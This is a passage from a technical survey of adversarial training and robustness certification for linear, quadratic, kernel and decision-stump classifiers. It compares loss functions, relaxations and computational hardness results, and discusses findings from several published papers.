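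Any allowed perturbation gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Liu and colleagues choose the rival whose weights differ most from those of the true class, measured in the dual norm, and use the perturbation that most raises that rival's score relative to the true class's. In the example with scores δ₁ and −δ₁, this gives the exact value of 1.408. However, the choice doesn't depend on the scores, so in the earlier table the method selects B at both radii, although A can raise the loss more at ε = 0.25. Trying the corresponding perturbation for each of the K − 1 rivals and keeping the largest loss gives a bound at least as tight and still takes little compute.

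Liu and colleagues use their bound to show that, at a large enough radius, zero weights minimise the worst-case cross-entropy, so training produces a constant classifier. The radius in their proof depends on the weights and grows without limit as the weights shrink, but a simpler argument works for any radius of at least ‖x‖. Their model has no offsets, so the adversary can move the input to the origin, where every score is zero and the loss is log K for any weights. Zero weights give this loss at every input, so no other weights can do better.

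### An attack that cross-entropy misses

Maximising the loss is not always the best way to cause an error. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) show this in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* with a linear classifier that takes two input features and scores class 1 as −x₂, class 2 as −x₁ and class 3 as x₁. The input is (0, −1), the true class is 1 and the l2 radius is 0.8.

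| Perturbation | Scores of classes 1, 2, 3 | Hinge loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.551 |
| (0, 0.8) | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.8 | 0.970 |
| (0.566, 0.566) | 0.434, −0.566, 0.566 | 1.131 | 0.920 |

The perturbation (0, 0.8) maximises cross-entropy. It lowers the true class's score and narrows its lead over both other classes, but the true class still scores highest. The perturbation (0.566, 0.566) maximises the hinge loss and makes the classifier predict class 3. Its cross-entropy is lower because it pushes class 2 further behind the true class. By symmetry, (−0.566, 0.566) makes the classifier predict class 2.

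The point (0, 0.8) is the exact maximiser of cross-entropy, so the missed attack isn't a failure of the search. The mismatch occurs for any radius from 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 up to 1. Below that range no attack succeeds, and from 1 upwards the cross-entropy attack succeeds too. At radius 0.8, the exact value is 0.970, and Liu and colleagues' lower and upper bounds are 0.920 and 1.188. Khim and Loh's looser treatment of the scores would give 1.536.

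Exact training can give a guarantee of robustness even though the adversary maximises a surrogate loss, which is an upper bound on the error, instead of the error itself. If any allowed perturbation causes an error, some other class scores at least as high as the true class, so the cross-entropy there is at least log 2. A worst-case cross-entropy below log 2 therefore proves that no attack succeeds, including attacks that the loss-maximising adversary would not choose. Robey and colleagues' more general claim that training against a surrogate loss gives no such guarantee is thus too strong for exact training.

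At the other extreme, a correct prediction gives the true class a probability above 1/K, so its loss is below log K. If the worst cross-entropy is at least log K, the perturbation that maximises it causes an error. The mismatch can therefore occur only between log 2 and log K. This range is empty with two classes. With three it runs from 0.69 to 1.10, which includes the example's 0.970, and with 1,000 it extends to 6.91. Robey and colleagues describe a classifier that spreads its probability almost evenly over many classes, with the true class slightly ahead. Its prediction is right, but its loss is near log K. If the true class and one other class instead share nearly all the probability, and the other is slightly ahead, the prediction is wrong but the loss is only about log 2.

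Their remedy is to let the adversary maximise each difference s_j − s_y separately and choose the largest, while training still minimises cross-entropy at the resulting perturbation. For a linear classifier, this adversary is the same as in the exact hinge formula and always finds a successful attack if one exists. However, the training objective is no longer convex. When two rival classes tie for the largest difference, a tiny change in the weights can switch the attack from one to the other and make the cross-entropy jump, which cannot happen with a convex function. The objective is also only a lower bound on the exact cross-entropy.

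Evidence from neural networks suggests that the mismatch has only a modest effect on training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, Robey and colleagues trained the same network once with a ten-step cross-entropy attack and once with a ten-step margin attack, then tested both trained models against APGD, a separate attack. With the best checkpoint from each run, accuracy under attack was 44.4% after training against the cross-entropy attack and 44.3% after training against the margin attack. At the end of training, the accuracies were 42.6% and 44.1%, respectively. These are l∞ results for nonlinear models, where neither attack is sure to find its maximum, so they are weak evidence about linear classifiers under l2.

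### Choosing between hinge and cross-entropy

The exact hinge is the natural first choice for a linear classifier with many classes. It requires only K − 1 norm calculations per example, and its average is an upper bound on the robust error. The cross-entropy bound, divided by log 2, is also an upper bound on the robust error, and under l2 it is smooth wherever no two classes have the same weights. It suits gradient methods and models that need class probabilities, but it can overstate the worst loss by almost log(K − 1).

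However, an exact loss does not always produce the better classifier. Suppose three equally common classes are single points at −1, 0 and 1 on a line, and ε = 0.9. The adversary can't move the two outer points to the same place, so a classifier can classify both of them robustly and make robust errors only on the middle class. Exact cross-entropy training produces such a classifier, with weights of about −0.37, 0 and 0.37. The exact hinge and the bounded cross-entropy both give zero weights whenever ε is above 0.75, so their predictions don't depend on the input and are right for at most one class.

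The cross-entropy bound fails here because of the middle class. When the weights are small, exact cross-entropy depends mainly on the average of the score differences. At the middle point, a perturbation that raises one outer class's score lowers the other's by the same amount, so the average barely changes. The bound includes an increase for each outer class and ignores the matching decreases. In general, with classes of equal size, exact cross-entropy training gives zero weights only once a single ball of radius ε can contain all the class averages. On this line, that happens at ε = 1.

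With three or four classes and l2 perturbations, exact cross-entropy is therefore worth the extra search. Under l1 it is practical with any number of classes, as long as there is enough compute to evaluate the loss at 2d corners. In other cases, one can train one classifier with the exact hinge and another with the cross-entropy bound, then compare their robust errors, since the robust error of a linear classifier is easy to compute however it was trained. An example is a robust error exactly when s_j − s_y + ε‖w_j − w_y‖∗ is zero or more for some rival class j.

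There seems to be no published comparison of these two objectives for multiclass linear classifiers. Shen and colleagues derive both, but all their experiments use binary cross-entropy, where the relaxation gap is zero. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) compares cross-entropy with the 0-1 loss rather than with the hinge loss. It gives sharper lower bounds on the adversarial risk of models trained with cross-entropy than earlier work, which covered only the 0-1 loss. These bounds limit how low the risk can go but don't show which loss trains the more robust classifier.

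## Quadratic, kernel and threshold-based classifiers

Quadratic classifiers, kernel machines and sums of decision stumps are nonlinear in the input, but their scores can still be linear in the parameters that training adjusts. The worst-case loss is then convex in those parameters for any norm, but how hard it is to compute depends on both the model and the norm. It is easy to compute for quadratics under l2 perturbations and for stumps under l∞ perturbations, but hard for quadratics under l∞ and for stumps under l2.

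### Quadratics over a ball and a box

A quadratic classifier predicts the sign of xᵀQx + g·x + h, where Q is a symmetric matrix. After a perturbation, the score is a quadratic function of δ. Take the score 4 − xᵀAx, where A has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and a positive example at x = (0, 0). Its margin is 4, and a perturbation lowers it by

δᵀAδ = 2δ₁² + 2δ₁δ₂ + 2δ₂²

| Limit on δ at radius 1 | A worst δ | Fall in margin | Robust margin |
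|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| l2 | (0.71, 0.71) | 3 | 1 |
| l∞ | (1, 1) | 6 | −2 |

Under an l2 constraint of radius 1, the largest possible drop in the margin is the largest eigenvalue of A. The matrix has eigenvalue 3 in the direction (1, 1) and eigenvalue 1 in the direction (1, −1). A perturbation with length a along the first direction and b along the second lowers the margin by 3a² + b². Since a² + b² is at most 1, the adversary's best choice is to put the whole perturbation along the first direction, which lowers the margin by 3. Computing the largest eigenvalue takes time polynomial in the number of inputs, so it is feasible even with thousands of them.

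This works because rotation does not change the ball. Aligning the axes with the eigenvectors therefore removes the cross term 2δ₁δ₂ without changing the constraint. The same rotation tilts the box, so its constraints combine the new coordinates.

This quadratic is convex, so its maximum over a box is at one of the 2ᵈ corners. There are about a million corners with 20 inputs, and about 10^236 with the 784 pixels of a small digit image. No efficient method is likely to work in general, because the problem includes maximum cut, which is NP-hard, as a special case. For any graph, some A makes δᵀAδ equal to the sum of (δᵤ − δᵥ)² over the edges.

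A convex quadratic is easy to maximise over the l1 ball, because only the 2d corners need checking. If the quadratic curves downwards in some directions, its maximum may lie away from the corners, and the l1 problem is also NP-hard, because a theorem of Motzkin and Straus reduces finding the largest clique in a graph to it. Of the three balls, only the l2 ball stays easy for every quadratic.

The S-lemma explains why. When x isn't at the centre of the quadratic, the fall in margin has a linear term as well, say δᵀAδ + 2v·δ, and the eigenvalues alone no longer give the maximum. The lemma states that the fall is at most t throughout the ball exactly when some λ ≥ 0 satisfies

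t + λ(‖δ‖₂² − ε²) − δᵀAδ − 2v·δ ≥ 0  for every δ, inside the ball or not.

One direction is immediate, since the λ term is never positive inside the ball. Conversely, Boyd and Vandenberghe prove that a suitable λ exists whenever the bound t holds, even if the quadratic is not convex. A quadratic is nonnegative everywhere exactly when a certain symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalue, so finding the smallest t is an SDP. In the example with v = (1, 1) and ε = 1, the condition becomes t ≥ λ + 2/(λ − 3) with λ > 3. The right side is smallest at λ = 3 + √2, where it equals the exact maximum, 3 + 2√2 ≈ 5.83.

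### The semidefinite relaxation of the box

A box imposes d constraints, δⱼ² ≤ ε², and the S-lemma covers only one. Using a separate multiplier λⱼ for each constraint still gives an upper bound, but the bound may exceed the true maximum. If the quadratic has no linear term, the bound is ε²Σⱼ λⱼ for any multipliers such that Σⱼ λⱼδⱼ² is at least δᵀAδ for every δ. Finding the smallest such bound is again an SDP. The relaxation replaces the box with an ellipsoid that contains it.

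In the example with two inputs, λ = (3, 3) gives a bound of 6, so the relaxation gap is zero. A gap can appear with three inputs. If A has 2 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere, the maximization at radius 1 is the maximum cut problem for a triangle. The true maximum is 8, and the SDP gives 9.

Nesterov proved in 1998 that for a convex quadratic the true maximum is at least 2/π, or about 64%, of the SDP value. His argument also yields an attack, which uses an equivalent form of the SDP whose solution is a covariance matrix. The attack draws a Gaussian vector with that covariance and sets each δⱼ to ε times the sign of the matching entry. On average, the quadratic's value at this δ is at least 2/π of the SDP value. Goemans and Williamson had already proved a ratio of about 88% for matrices that come from maximum cut. For quadratics that curve upward in some directions and downward in others, the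 guarantee weakens to a factor that grows with the logarithm of d.

### Squared error with several outputs

The same quadratic appears in linear regression. With one output, the worst-case squared error has a closed form for every norm, but with several outputs it generally does not. *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018) poses the attack on a regression model as maximising ‖Jδ‖₂² over an lp ball, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. This expression is a first-order approximation for a neural network but exact for a linear model, where J is the weight matrix W.

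Suppose a model outputs x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂. A perturbation δ changes these outputs by a total squared amount of δ₁² + δ₂² + (δ₁ + δ₂)², which equals δᵀAδ from the earlier example. If the outputs were correct before the attack, the worst squared error at radius 1 is therefore 3 under l2 and 6 under l∞.

If the outputs are wrong even without a perturbation, a linear term appears, and the S-lemma gives the exact l2 value. Rearranging the lemma's matrix condition so that W enters linearly makes exact l2 training a semidefinite program (SDP) for any number of outputs. Under l1, checking the 2d corners of the l1 ball again gives the exact value. Under l∞, even evaluating the objective is NP-hard when the number of outputs can grow with the number of inputs.

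### Training quadratic classifiers

Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, study classifiers that predict the sign of a degree-2 polynomial under l∞ perturbations. They assume that some such classifier makes no robust errors at radius ε. Finding a classifier that does nearly as well at the same radius is computationally hard, but they give an efficient algorithm whose guarantee holds at a radius smaller by a factor of order √log d. The square root is consistent with the accuracy of the SDP, because a quadratic form scales with the square of the radius, so a factor of log d in its value corresponds to √log d in the radius. Their hardness result is for l∞ perturbations, so it does not rule out exact training under l2.

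Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci (2024), in *Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization*, carry out exact adversarial training under l2 perturbations for a two-layer network. Its hidden units compute 0.09z² + 0.5z + 0.47, a quadratic approximation to the ReLU, so the output is a quadratic function of the input. They optimise over matrices that determine the coefficients of this quadratic, rather than over the network's weights. The output is linear in these matrices, but it involves products of the two layers' weights, which make the training problem nonconvex in the weights.

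Write the margin of example i under perturbation as δᵀQᵢδ + gᵢ·δ + hᵢ. By the S-lemma, it stays at or above mᵢ throughout the ball exactly when, for some λᵢ ≥ 0, the matrix

[ λᵢI + Qᵢ  gᵢ/2 ]
[ gᵢᵀ/2  hᵢ − λᵢε² − mᵢ ]

has no negative eigenvalue. (The paper prints this condition once with the wrong sign for mᵢ.) The training program minimises a convex, nonincreasing loss of the mᵢ plus a penalty. Kuelbs and colleagues prove that its optimal value equals that of the original network problem, provided the network has enough hidden units, for which 2(d + 1) always suffices. The proof also needs first-layer weight vectors of length 1 and a penalty on the absolute second-layer weights.

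For l∞ perturbations, one can replace λᵢI with a diagonal matrix of separate multipliers and λᵢε² with ε² times their sum. The program is still an SDP, but it minimises a relaxed objective.

Kuelbs and colleagues trained against l2 perturbations but reported accuracy under l∞ attacks. On the Wisconsin Breast Cancer data, they trained with an l2 radius of 1.5 and attacked with single-step FGSM.

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Weakest l∞ attack | Strongest l∞ attack |
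|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, standard | 99.3% | 86.4% | 15.0% |
| Breast cancer, adversarial | 99.3% | 86.4% | 76.4% |
| Ionosphere, standard | 83.1% | 76.1% | 52.1% |
| Ionosphere, adversarial | 80.3% | 76.1% | 64.8% |

The attack radii range from 0.5 to 0.9 on the first dataset and from 0.05 to 0.25 on the second. FGSM may not find the worst corner of the perturbation box for a quadratic classifier, so true robust accuracy may be lower than measured. The samples are also small. The Ionosphere figures are consistent with a test set of 71 examples, so the difference in clean accuracy would be only two examples.

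The evidence for l2 itself comes from the Euclidean distance between an input and the decision boundary, which an SDP computes exactly for a quadratic classifier. On the breast cancer data, the average distance for correctly classified examples grew as the training radius rose from 0 to about 1.5, while clean accuracy stayed above 99%. Above a radius of about 2.3, the classifier predicted only the majority class.

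The exact program needs a semidefinite constraint of size d + 1 for every training example, which limits it to small problems. For larger ones, Kuelbs and colleagues use gradient-based training and replace only the last two layers of an image network with quadratic ones. Trained on 1% of CIFAR-10, the quadratic layers raised accuracy under an l∞ attack of radius 8/255 from 17.0% to 30.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.0% to 93.4%. The perturbation ball used in training surrounds the features that enter those layers. The method does not limit how far a change in the pixels can move those features, so the improvement is empirical and comes with no guarantee.

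### Decision stumps and the shared budget

A decision stump compares one input with a threshold and outputs one of two values. Boosting adds stumps one at a time, choosing each to reduce the loss of the current sum, and classifies by the sign of the final sum. Grouping the stumps by input turns this sum into Σⱼ gⱼ(xⱼ), where each gⱼ is a step function.

Under l∞, each input can move by up to ε independently of the others. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, therefore find the exact worst margin one input at a time. For each input, they check the values that gⱼ takes between xⱼ − ε and xⱼ + ε, keep the one that lowers the margin most, and add up the results. With T stumps, this takes O(T log T) time, mostly to sort the thresholds.

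Under an l2 constraint, moving one input leaves less room to move the others. If three inputs each have a nearby threshold, and crossing it lowers the margin, then crossing one threshold leaves less room to cross the other two.

| Input | Distance to threshold | Squared cost | Fall in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.71 | 0.50 | 3 |
| B | 0.71 | 0.50 | 3 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.64 | 4 |

At radius 1, the adversary can cross a set of thresholds only if the squared distances to them sum to at most 1. Choosing which thresholds to cross is the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items under a weight limit.

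| Calculation | Thresholds crossed | Fall in margin |
|---|---|---|
| Exact l2 | A and B | 6 |
| Largest fall first | C | 4 |
| Fractional bound | C and 72% of A | 6.16 |
| Exact l∞ at radius 1 | A, B and C | 10 |

A search that takes the largest fall first starts with C, which uses 0.64 of the budget and leaves too little for A or B. A search that takes the largest fall per unit of budget first also starts with C and has the same problem. If the example's margin is 5, an attack exists but both searches miss it. The fractional bound is calculated as if the adversary could cross part of a threshold and get part of the fall. If the margin is 6.1, no l2 attack succeeds, but the fractional bound can't prove it.

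Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, prove that deciding whether a successful attack exists is NP-complete for every p strictly between 0 and ∞, which includes l1 and l2. Their proof maps each knapsack item to an input, the item's weight to the amount of the perturbation limit used in reaching a threshold, and its value to the resulting fall in margin. If the limit is on the number of inputs changed (p = 0), every change counts equally toward it, so the adversary can choose the changes that reduce the margin most.

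The adversary's problem is easy for a linear score, even though the inputs share an l2 budget. Moving an input half as far lowers the score half as much and uses a quarter as much of the squared l2 budget, so the adversary can spread the budget in proportion to the weights without checking combinations of inputs. With a stump, the score doesn't change until the input reaches the threshold, where it jumps. The problem is hard when these jumps are combined with a shared budget. Under l∞ the jumps remain, but the problem is easy again because each input has its own budget.

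The worst-case perturbation for a single decision tree is easy to compute under every norm, even though the tree's output is discontinuous. Each leaf corresponds to a box of inputs, and clipping each coordinate of x to the box's range gives the nearest point in that box. Checking the distance to every leaf takes time proportional to the number of leaves times d.

| Model | Exact check under l∞ | Exact check under l1 or l2 |
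|---|---|---|
| One tree | linear time | linear time |
| Sum of stumps | T log T | NP-complete |
| Sum of deeper trees | NP-complete | NP-complete |

### Upper bounds for stumps and trees

Knapsack is NP-hard, but dividing the budget into a grid gives a good approximation quickly. Wang and colleagues process the inputs in order and record the lowest margin reachable with each amount of budget. They round in the adversary's favour, so the result is a valid upper bound on the worst loss. In the example, steps of 0.01 in the squared budget give the exact fall of 6. With steps of 0.3, the rounding lets the adversary cross C together with A or B, which raises the bound to at least 7.

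The printed recursion subtracts the distance moved from the radius, which is correct for l1. Under l2 the squared distances add up, so the grid must divide the squared radius. Subtracting plain distances would count A and B together as 1.41, which exceeds the budget of 1, and would therefore miss the worst attack.

Wang and colleagues measured the relaxation gap by comparing the grid method with an exact integer program on sums of 20 stumps under l1 perturbations. The two methods gave the same robust error on two of five datasets. On the other three, the grid method's robust error was at most 0.1 percentage points higher (for example, 9.69% against 9.64% on images of the digits 2 and 6), and it ran 40 to 120 times faster. Evidently, the bounds can be tight for models this small despite the hardness theorem.

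A simpler bound for l∞ perturbations finds the worst case for each stump or tree separately and adds them up. It allows impossible attacks, such as moving the same input coordinate up for one stump and down for another. Andriushchenko and Hein use it for sums of trees, where the exact check is NP-hard, and also try it on stumps, where they can compare it with exact training.

### Training stumps and trees

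When the threshold of a new stump is fixed, the worst-case loss is convex in the stump's two output values for any set of perturbations. Andriushchenko and Hein minimise this loss for every input j and candidate threshold, and keep the best stump. They only need to check thresholds just outside the range xᵢⱼ ± ε of some training example i. Each new stump is therefore the best possible addition to the current sum, but the whole sum may not be optimal because boosting never revises earlier stumps.

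| Dataset and l∞ radius | Normal training | Exact robust loss | Stump-by-stump bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 0.3 | 98.5% | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| Diabetes, 0.05 | 54.5% | 31.8% | 33.1% |
| Digits 2 and 6, 0.3 | 99.9% | 9.2% | 9.1% |
| Sandals and sneakers, 0.1 | 100% | 10.8% | 11.8% |
| Signs: speed 100 and roadworks, 8/255 | 9.9% | 6.7% | 8.9% |

The figures are exact robust errors on test data. Of the eight datasets, training on the exact loss gave the lower robust error on three and training on the bound did so on four, with one tie. Training on the bound took about a quarter of the time. Exact training guarantees the best step on the training loss, but with differences this small, that advantage does not reliably carry over to new data. Both kinds of robust training raised clean error moderately, from 1.7% to 3.0% on the digits.

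On digit images, robust training seems to help by changing where trees place their thresholds. More than 80% of the pixels are exactly 0 or 1, and the adversary can change each by up to 0.3. Robustly trained trees place almost all their thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7, where those pixels cannot cross them, whereas normally trained trees often place them close to 0 or 1.

For sums of trees of depth 4, Andriushchenko and Hein train on the tree-by-tree bound and get a robust error of 3.8% on the digits 2 and 6. The bound on this error is 4.1%, and on all eight datasets the bound is within half a percentage point of the exact value. It can be much looser on normally trained trees (47.1% against 37.6% on one dataset), so minimising the bound also seems to tighten it. Training on attacks found by random search gave a robust error of 15.1% on the digits and did worse than training on the bound on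 every dataset. But the search ran for only ten iterations and half of the training data was clean, so a stronger attack might have narrowed the difference.

Wang and colleagues train on their grid bound instead, which extends the method to l1 and l2. They raise the radius gradually as they add stumps, because starting with a large radius makes it harder for later stumps to use combinations of inputs. For l2, they compare these stumps with ones trained for l∞.

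| Dataset | l∞ training radius | l2 radius | l2 robust error, l∞ training | l2 robust error, l2 training | Clean error, l∞ and l2 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 0.7 | 99.3% | 39.4% | 4.4%, 8.8% |
| Sandals and sneakers | 0.2 | 0.4 | 81.1% | 49.6% | 9.3%, 14.6% |
| Digits 1 and 5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 66.5% | 36.6% | 1.3%, 4.4% |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 85.5% | 77.0% | 3.9%, 13.7% |

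Training against l∞ perturbations of radius 0.3 gives little protection against an l2 adversary with radius 0.8, because that adversary can move one pixel by 0.8 and cross thresholds that a change of 0.3 can't reach. An adversary who can set a single input feature to any value defeats the l∞-trained stumps on 95.6% of the breast cancer examples.

The l2 errors are the shares of examples that the verification method could not certify, so part of the difference between the two training methods may come from looser bounds on the l∞-trained stumps. The paper also reports l2 errors for normally trained stumps, but on three of the four datasets these repeat l∞ errors from another table, so they can't be used as a baseline.

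Training deeper trees for l2 is even harder, because crossing splits on the path to a leaf can use up the perturbation budget. At radius 1, moving an example across a split 0.8 away leaves only √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6 for splits on other inputs. With three to five trees of depth 5, l2 training reduced the uncertified error on all four datasets. On the digits 2 and 6, however, it fell only from 100% to 93.6%, while clean error rose from 3.1% to 19.8%.

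### Kernel machines and balls in feature space

A kernel machine scores an input x by the inner product of a weight vector f with features φ(x), which may be infinite in number. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the inner product of φ(x) and φ(x′) without computing either feature vector. If the adversary could perturb the features directly within a Euclidean ball of radius ρ, the linear formula would apply and the margin would fall by ρ‖f‖, where ‖f‖ is the length of f in feature space.

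The real adversary perturbs x, and the map φ bends the l2 ball around x into a curved set. For a Gaussian kernel of width 1, k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖₂²/2), every φ(x) has length 1, so this set lies on the surface of a sphere. Two inputs at distance r have features at distance

√(2 − 2exp(−r²/2))

For r = 0.5 this is 0.485. A feature-space ball of that radius contains every point an l2 adversary with ε = 0.5 can reach, along with many points that no input maps to. Letting the adversary use the whole ball gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and this bound is convex in f and easy to compute.

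The bound can be loose. If f = φ(c) for some point c, then ‖f‖ = 1 and the score is a single bump centred at c. The score is 1 at x = c, and the worst input at distance 0.5 lowers it to 0.88, a fall of 0.12 compared with a bound of 0.485. Even where the bump is steepest, the fall is only about 0.30.

A quadratic classifier is also a kernel machine, so its feature-ball bound can be compared directly with the exact answer. For the earlier matrix A, with x at the origin and an l2 radius of 1, the bound is the square root of the sum of A's squared entries, √10 ≈ 3.16, and the exact fall is 3. If A is the d × d identity matrix, the bound is √d and the exact value is 1. The S-lemma closes this gap but requires solving an SDP.

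The Gaussian kernel depends on Euclidean distance, so it suits l2 far better than l∞. With 784 inputs and ε = 0.1, a ball of radius 0.10 in feature space encloses the l2 ball. The corners of the l∞ box are 2.8 away from x, so enclosing the box takes a radius of 1.40. Once the radius reaches 1, which happens at ε ≈ 1.18 under l2, the bound can't certify any prediction because no score can exceed ‖f‖.

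Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025) develop this relaxation for regression in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*. With squared error, the worst-case loss over a feature ball is (|y − f(x)| + ρ‖f‖)², the kernel version of the linear formula. They prove that this is never below the worst-case loss over the matching set of inputs. Their solver adapts the reweighting method for linear regression, replacing ridge regression with kernel ridge regression, which penalises ‖f‖². Each fit takes O(n³) time for n examples.

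For the Gaussian kernel, their table of matching radii mistakenly uses the squared distance between features instead of the distance. With width 1 and ε = 0.5, it gives ρ = 0.235 instead of 0.485. A ball of radius 0.235 covers input changes only up to about 0.24, so anyone relying on the table would get about half the protection they expected.

Ribeiro and colleagues also extend their noise-independent default radius to kernels, where it is proportional to 1/√n. Let σ be the size of the noise and R the norm of the true function. Up to constants, they bound the squared error in recovering that function by σR/√n. Kernel ridge regression has the same bound if its penalty is tuned to σ/R, but the bound becomes (σ² + R²)/√n if the penalty is chosen without knowing that ratio. For σ = 0.1 and R = 10, the numerators are 1 and about 100. These are upper bounds, so the actual errors may differ by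 much less.

On the Abalone dataset, they measured R² with and without attacks on the test inputs.

| Training | No attack | l2 attack, 0.1 | l∞ attack, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge, cross-validated | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Feature ball, default radius | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Feature ball, radius 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature ball, radius 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Attacks on inputs, l2 | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.14 |

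Training on the relaxation did much better under attack than training on perturbed inputs, which hardly improved on kernel ridge regression. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the feature-space problem is easier to optimise. The comparison may also be uneven, because the training radius for the input attacks is 0.05 in the text but 0.1 in the table. The guarantee probably explains little of the gain at feature radius 0.01. For a Gaussian kernel of width 1, that ball covers only input changes of about 0.01, a tenth of the attack radius. Most of the benefit must therefore come from a smaller ‖f‖, which makes the fitted function change more slowly.

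The paper leaves classification to future work, but the two-class formula carries over directly. For the hinge loss, the relaxed problem is

minimise over f:  (1/n) Σᵢ max{ 0, 1 − yᵢf(xᵢ) + ρ‖f‖ }

The best f is a weighted sum of the training features φ(xᵢ), so the problem is an SOCP with n unknown coefficients. With the linear kernel k(x, x′) = x·x′, the feature map leaves x unchanged, ρ equals ε, and the program is the exact l2 problem for a linear classifier without an offset.

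## Minimising the number of robust errors

Quadratic and kernel classifiers keep the convex loss but make the worst perturbation harder to find. If we instead keep the score linear and minimise the robust error, we can still find the worst perturbation with one norm calculation, but choosing the weights can take exponential time. How hard the weights are to choose depends on what we assume about label errors.

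### Robust errors as margin errors

Dividing w by its dual norm turns a robust error into a margin of at most ε, so without an offset, minimising the robust error is the same problem as

minimise over w with ‖w‖∗ = 1:  the share of examples with yᵢ w·xᵢ ≤ ε

Learning theorists call this problem learning a halfspace with a margin, and they studied it long before adversarial training. The difficulty comes from the number of errors, which stays constant under most small changes to w and jumps when an example crosses the threshold, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists and cannot be used to improve w. The constraint ‖w‖∗ = 1 is not convex, but we can replace it with the convex constraint ‖w‖∗ ≤ 1, because scaling a shorter w up to norm 1 only increases the positive margins.

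When the number of input coordinates, d, is small, exhaustive search finds the l2 optimum. A hard-margin SVM trained only on the examples that the best classifier gets robustly right also gets them robustly right, because it has the largest possible minimum margin on them. At most d of those examples determine this SVM, so it is enough to train an SVM on every group of up to d training examples and keep the one with the fewest robust errors on the whole training set. With 1,000 examples, there are about 500,000 groups for d = 2, but more than 10²³ for d = 10.

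### When some halfspace makes no robust errors

Suppose some halfspace is robustly right on all the training data. Finding one means finding a w that satisfies

yᵢ w·z > 0  for every example i and every allowed perturbed input z = xᵢ + δ

Each of these constraints is linear in w, so the solutions form a convex set even though there are infinitely many constraints. For l1, l2 and l∞ balls, the strict version of the hinge program is an LP or an SOCP that solves the problem.

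*Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel and colleagues, 2020) proves the more general result that searching for a robust halfspace takes polynomial time as long as the perturbation set has a polynomial-time separation oracle. The oracle takes a point z and either confirms that the adversary can reach it or returns a hyperplane with z on one side and every reachable point on the other. For example, if the reachable points form a disc of radius 0.5 around (1, 1), the point (2, 1) is out of reach, and the line x₁ = 1.75 separates it from the disc.

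The proof uses the ellipsoid method, which keeps an ellipsoid that contains the solutions it is looking for and repeatedly shrinks it:

1. Take the centre of the ellipsoid as the candidate w.
2. For each training example, look for an allowed z with y w·z ≤ 0. If no example has one, w is a solution.
3. Otherwise, every solution v satisfies y v·z > 0 and therefore lies on a known side of a hyperplane through the centre. Discard the other half of the ellipsoid, enclose the remaining half in the smallest possible ellipsoid, and repeat.

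Step 2 is itself a search for a point in a convex set, namely the overlap between the reachable inputs and the inputs that w misclassifies. A second ellipsoid search, this time over z, either finds a point in the overlap or shows that there is none. The separation oracle supplies the cuts for the reachable set, and w supplies them for the misclassified set. (If the reachable set is not convex, its convex hull can take its place.)

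Each cut shrinks the volume by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(d+1))), or about 0.5% when d = 100. If b bits are enough to write down the numbers involved, the search needs on the order of d²b cuts. With d = 100 and b = 32, that is 320,000 candidates for w, and checking each one against a single example may take another 320,000 oracle calls. The theorem therefore shows that the problem is tractable but does not give a practical solver. An l2 ball doesn't need the inner search, because step 2 can be done directly with the norm formula.

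The outer search needs only a way to carry out step 2, so it also works for classifiers that are linear in fixed features of the input. For quadratic classifiers, step 2 can be carried out using the S-lemma under l2 perturbations, but it is NP-hard under l∞ perturbations.

Montasser and colleagues also prove a partial converse. Any procedure that computes the robust 0-1 loss of every halfspace, including those with nonzero offsets, can be used to build an approximate separation oracle. Given a point z, the oracle searches for a halfspace that labels every reachable input +1 and z −1, computing the robust loss to check whether each candidate labels all the reachable inputs correctly. If the search finds such a halfspace, its boundary is a separating hyperplane. Otherwise, z is within a chosen small distance of the reachable set.

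The second theorem proves that an approximate oracle is necessary for computing the robust loss, but a learner might succeed without computing this loss for every halfspace. The theorem therefore does not establish a necessary condition for efficient robust learning, although the paper's abstract describes the two theorems as necessary and sufficient conditions for it. For example, suppose the adversary may again remove any group of features without a forbidden pair, but the data also contain a feature that equals the label and that the adversary cannot change. A halfspace that uses only this feature makes no robust errors and is easy to find, although computing the robust loss of other halfspaces remains NP-hard.

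Learning a robust classifier requires hardly more data than learning an ordinary one. If the perturbation set is convex and symmetric about zero, training and test robust error differ by at most τ with high probability once the number of examples is of order d/τ², which is also the rate for ordinary errors.

### Random label flips

Suppose that some w* gives every input a margin above ε under its true label, but noise then flips each label with the same probability η < 1/2. Usually no halfspace robustly fits all the noisy labels, so the feasibility search fails. Since w* is wrong only on the flipped examples, its robust error is η. Montasser and colleagues show that minimising a convex loss can still produce a halfspace with robust error close to η.

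The hinge loss is unsuitable because an input that w classifies easily becomes very costly when its label is flipped. The replacement is a loss with two slopes:

φ(m) = (1 − λ)(1 − m/ε) for m ≤ ε,  and λ(1 − m/ε) for m > ε

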